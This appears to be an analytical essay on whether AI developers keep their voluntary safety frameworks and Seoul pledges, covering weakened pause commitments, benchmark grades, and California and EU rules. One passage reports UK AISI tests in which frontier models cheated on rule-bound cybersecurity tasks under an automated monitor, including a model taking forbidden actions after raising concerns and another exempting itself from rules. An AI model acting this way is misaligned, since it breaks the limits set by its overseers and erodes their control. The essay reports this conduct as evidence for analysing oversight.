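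In its framework, xAI committed to sharing the results of its safety evaluations, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's hacking abilities also exceeded thresholds in the draft framework. The final version, published in August 2025, left those thresholds out.

The first companies have gaps as well. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only after some period of broad internal use, so any risks from that use arose before testing was complete. Anthropic, by contrast, held back its Mythos model from general release in 2026 because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Frameworks are meant to produce costly decisions like this one, but the index doesn't establish whether Anthropic's framework required it or whether the company would have done the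 same without one.

### The pledges that companies weakened

According to the index, all three of the first companies have weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. Meta has done so too. Separately, Stelling and colleagues compared versions of Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks and found that the wording of both had become looser.

| Company | New version | What changed | Reason given |
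|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do | A rival might release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| xAI | August 2025 | "Would" became "may" in many places, and a commitment to outside testing of safeguards disappeared | None alongside the changes |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may weigh a model's added risk against competitors' models when deciding on release, and general wording replaced some numerical thresholds | None alongside the changes |
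| Anthropic | February 2026 | It dropped its promise to pause on its own, and would now consider a pause depending on competitors | A long public explanation |
| Meta | 2026 | It weakened its promise to stop development | None reported in the index |

The earlier version of Google DeepMind's safety framework described one threshold as AI that speeds up AI research to about twice its 2020–2024 rate. The later version refers only to "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. The earlier version also named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, while the later one mentions an "appropriate governance function."

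Companies may loosen a promise because they have learned that the original was badly designed, and their internal practice may not change. The reasons therefore matter, and the Seoul signatories had promised to publish them. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic did so and the other two companies they examined did not. But Anthropic's change goes further than the others and is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company can't control.

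The main argument for such changes is that if one developer stops while its rivals carry on with weaker safeguards, it loses its position and the world is hardly any safer. Anthropic had used this reasoning before 2026. Its previous framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

This is Olson's free-rider problem, and Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed the usual solution, that everyone act together. In 2026 both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also expressed support, but none of the companies offered to go first. The institute notes that a pause would happen only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify.

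The argument against conditional promises is that they can weaken each other. If each company measures its risks against what its rivals have already released, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them, and each can keep its promises while the total risk grows. One of the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board." Anthropic published the first framework and has the highest-graded one, so its decision may have made it easier for others to retreat.

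### Whether the retreat breaks the pattern

Counting retreats would be a poor way to compare early and late companies. Mistral and Z.ai have published no framework, so they have none to weaken. Most of the followers' frameworks date from 2025, so, as with the utilities' carbon pledges, these companies have had less time to retreat. Companies that made firm promises also have more to take back than those that only wrote what they "may" do.

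The revised frameworks are a better basis for comparison. The institute collected its evidence after all five revisions, and the first three companies still had better grades for their frameworks than any other company, though Meta was close behind Google DeepMind. The first three also led on assessing risks, where each earned a C+ and no other company did better than a D+. The evidence therefore still supports the claim that the first companies do more than the followers, but not the claim that their promises are dependable.

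The invented utility Northfield shows how both can be true. It cut its emissions because the cuts were worth $6 million to it and cost $5 million. If the cost rose to $7 million, Northfield would stop, but its record up to then would still be better than Southmoor's. AI developers have more to lose by pausing as competition has grown. A company may have meant its promise in 2023, when a pause seemed far off and it expected to lose little from one, but decide in 2026 that it would lose too much.

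It is also unclear whether the first companies' pledges caused their lead. They were already ahead on safety research when they published their frameworks, and companies with more capable models face more scrutiny. As with the White House scores, which also favored the first signers, nobody has graded how the companies behaved before they made any pledge.

### How the models behave

Tests of the models don't depend on what companies choose to publish. Four of the nine indicators in the index's section on current harms are scores on safety benchmarks, which test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests. Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek, which didn't, scored much worse on these benchmarks than the other companies. Alibaba Cloud, which never signed, did better than reviewers had expected. In the grades for the whole section, which also reflect lawsuits,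 privacy and military work, Alibaba Cloud ranks above three signatories: Meta, xAI and Mistral.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules and used an automated monitor to check every step for violations. Nobody told the models to cheat, but The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all of them tried. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself.

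OpenAI and Anthropic both published frameworks before Seoul, so an early framework doesn't guarantee a model that follows rules. But these results can't show whether late joiners do worse, since AISI tested only those two companies' models. They also don't show that either company broke its pledge. In their frameworks, companies promise to test for severe risks and respond to them, and a company could do both and still release a model that cheats on a hacking exercise.

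A test of this kind could provide evidence about pledges if researchers ran it on models from both signatories and non-signatories, and on models that each company released before and after it published its framework. They would still have to separate the framework's effect from that of the models' growing abilities, since a more capable model may find more ways to cheat.

### The promises that have become law

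Some of what companies promised in Seoul is no longer voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

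The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, under which developers of the riskiest models give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety and security. Mistral may therefore have given regulators a framework that it has not published. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

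A framework that a company publishes because California requires one gives little evidence of whether the company would have volunteered. Similarly, the EPA closed Climate Leaders when mandatory reporting took over much of its purpose. Anthropic now has separate documents for legal compliance and its voluntary policy. In December 2025 it published a compliance framework for the Californian and European rules, and two months later it revised its older voluntary policy. Researchers comparing early and late joiners would need to look at what companies do beyond the legal minimum, or use only frameworks from before these laws.

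The laws also give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks if they can be fined for breaking them. But Google DeepMind and xAI loosened their wording before California's law took effect, so the risk of fines explains at most part of this change.

Under both the Californian law and the European code, developers define their own danger thresholds, as they did in Seoul, and neither document fixes the level at which a company must stop. Developers still largely decide for themselves whether to stop while competitors continue, and the leading companies have retreated from their promise to stop in that situation.
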